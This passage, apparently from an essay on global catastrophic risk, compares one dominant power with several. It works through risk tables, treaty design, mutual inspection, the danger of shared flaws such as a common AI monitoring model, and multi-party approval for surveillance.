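The table shows how the effect of adding powers on total risk changes with the common share and q. For comparison, a single power's total risk is 0.021 when q is 0.001 and 0.025 when q is 0.005.

| Hidden-flaw risk common to all five | Total for five, q = 0.001 | Total for five, q = 0.005 | Break-even q |
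|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0050 |
| 10% | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.0045 |
| 30% | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.0035 |
| 77% | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.0012 |
| All | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0 |

If q is well above 0.005, one power is safer than five, however different the five designs are, because removing the hidden-flaw risk entirely would lower the risk by only 0.02. If q is 0.001, five powers are safer unless they share nearly all their flaws.

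With a 30 per cent common share and q = 0.005, the total risk with two powers is about 0.016, lower than with one or five. Four powers are about as risky as one. The second power provides nearly all the protection against separate hidden flaws, and each further power mainly adds another chance of ruin. This favours a small number of powers, provided that with only two, the survivor of a failure could rebuild.

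The answer also depends on how the powers behave. If rivalry doubled q to 0.01 for each of the five, their total risk would rise to about 0.055. If 30 per cent of the risk of ruining everybody also came from shared causes, the five powers' total would instead fall from 0.031 to just under 0.025, almost the same as for one power. If a singleton's builders, free from competition, took enough care to halve its hidden-flaw risk, its total would be 0.015. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to settle the question, but the sums show that lowering q does more for a plural world than adding members.

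### Separate designs, shared limits

Powers might lower q by cooperating on the few dangers that any of them could inflict on all, while keeping their own designs, laws and goals. Bostrom's argument from vulnerability supports only a limited form of global governance. He wants institutions that can prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control potentially ruinous technologies. He says they would not need the power to make states cooperate on many other issues.

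| Danger | What would limit it | Does it need one controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Many small harms, such as emissions | Agreed limits, with penalties afterwards | No, because a few cheats do little damage |
| Arms races and first strikes | Inspection, and force against a violator | Not if the other powers together can defeat any one |
| A weapon that a small group could build | Near-perfect policing everywhere | Perhaps, because one lax state is enough |
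| An unsuspected danger in a new technology | Delay and independent checks | No, and one controller may have fewer checks |
| Slow erosion of values by competition | Lasting limits on how powers compete | Perhaps, because cheating is gradual and pays |

Scientists have sometimes held back voluntarily. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. Bostrom and colleagues note that the pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. Nielsen describes a more recent case involving mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, which might evade immune defences. Many of the scientists working towards mirror life publicly explained the danger and abandoned the work.

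States with more to gain from breaking an agreement are harder to restrain. In the case of nuclear weapons, agreement without a world government reduced the danger but did not remove it. Bostrom credits treaties and other efforts with helping to limit the weapons to nine states, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But the superpowers had built up 70,000 warheads by 1986, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, even though he estimates that getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

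Bostrom also doubts that powers could agree in time. Negotiators have to explain the problem, answer objections, settle the terms and set up an institution, and one reluctant state can delay them for decades. A published discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Powers could prepare by agreeing in advance on who may halt a dangerous activity and for how long.

They could also make some policing easier by reducing the number of places that need it. Bostrom suggests that governments could have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Each power could have its own supplier and inspect the others'. This would lower N for that danger without merging the powers, though each would have to trust the inspections.

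Inspection may encourage risk-taking in the racing model, because inspectors learn how capable each rival is. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can discourage risk-taking in their model but also makes it harder to build trust. As a compromise, inspectors could report only whether a project meets the safety limit, not how close it is to success.

### Can the agreement become a shared flaw?

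A mistake in an agreement affects all its members. A treaty that requires a particular design is especially risky. If five powers had to install the same safety software, a fault in it would reach all five, just as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached its customers. A treaty that prohibits something leaves each power free to choose among the remaining designs. If the ban is a mistake, members usually lose only the benefits of what they gave up, although that could be fatal if they later needed it to survive.

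The powers also need to avoid depending on one monitoring system. If all the inspectors used the same AI model, a weapon that the model failed to recognise would pass every inspection. Each power could instead build its own detector, and people could investigate any alarm. This would produce more false alarms, but a weapon would go undetected only if every detector missed it. More powers with their own detectors therefore lower the risk, as long as an alarm starts an investigation instead of an attack.

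In the illustration, a treaty can introduce some uniformity and still lower the total risk. Suppose it lowers q from 0.005 to 0.001 but raises the common share of hidden-flaw risk from 30 to 50 per cent. The total risk for five powers falls from 0.031 to 0.015, well below the single power's 0.025. If the treaty made all their hidden flaws common, the total would be about 0.025, and five powers would have no advantage over one.

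Someone could also capture the institution that enforces the treaty. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must give permission before it operates. Suppose there are five parties, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive request and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a proper one. If all five must approve, almost no abusive requests get through, but 41 per cent of proper requests are blocked. If one approval is enough, almost no proper requests are blocked, but 41 per cent of abusive ones get through. Requiring three of the five keeps both errors below 1 per cent.

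Enforcement also must not create the singleton that the powers wanted to avoid. An institution strong enough to defeat every member could use that strength for other purposes. The members could instead keep their own forces and promise to act together against a violator. This works only while no single power is stronger than the rest combined, so they would need to limit the leader's advantage before it became decisive.

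The right to leave a treaty creates a similar difficulty, because a power that discovers a flaw in the treaty needs that right, but so does a power that wants to build the forbidden weapon. The members could make it easy to withdraw from rules about how systems are built and very hard to withdraw from bans on technologies that one power could use to ruin everybody.
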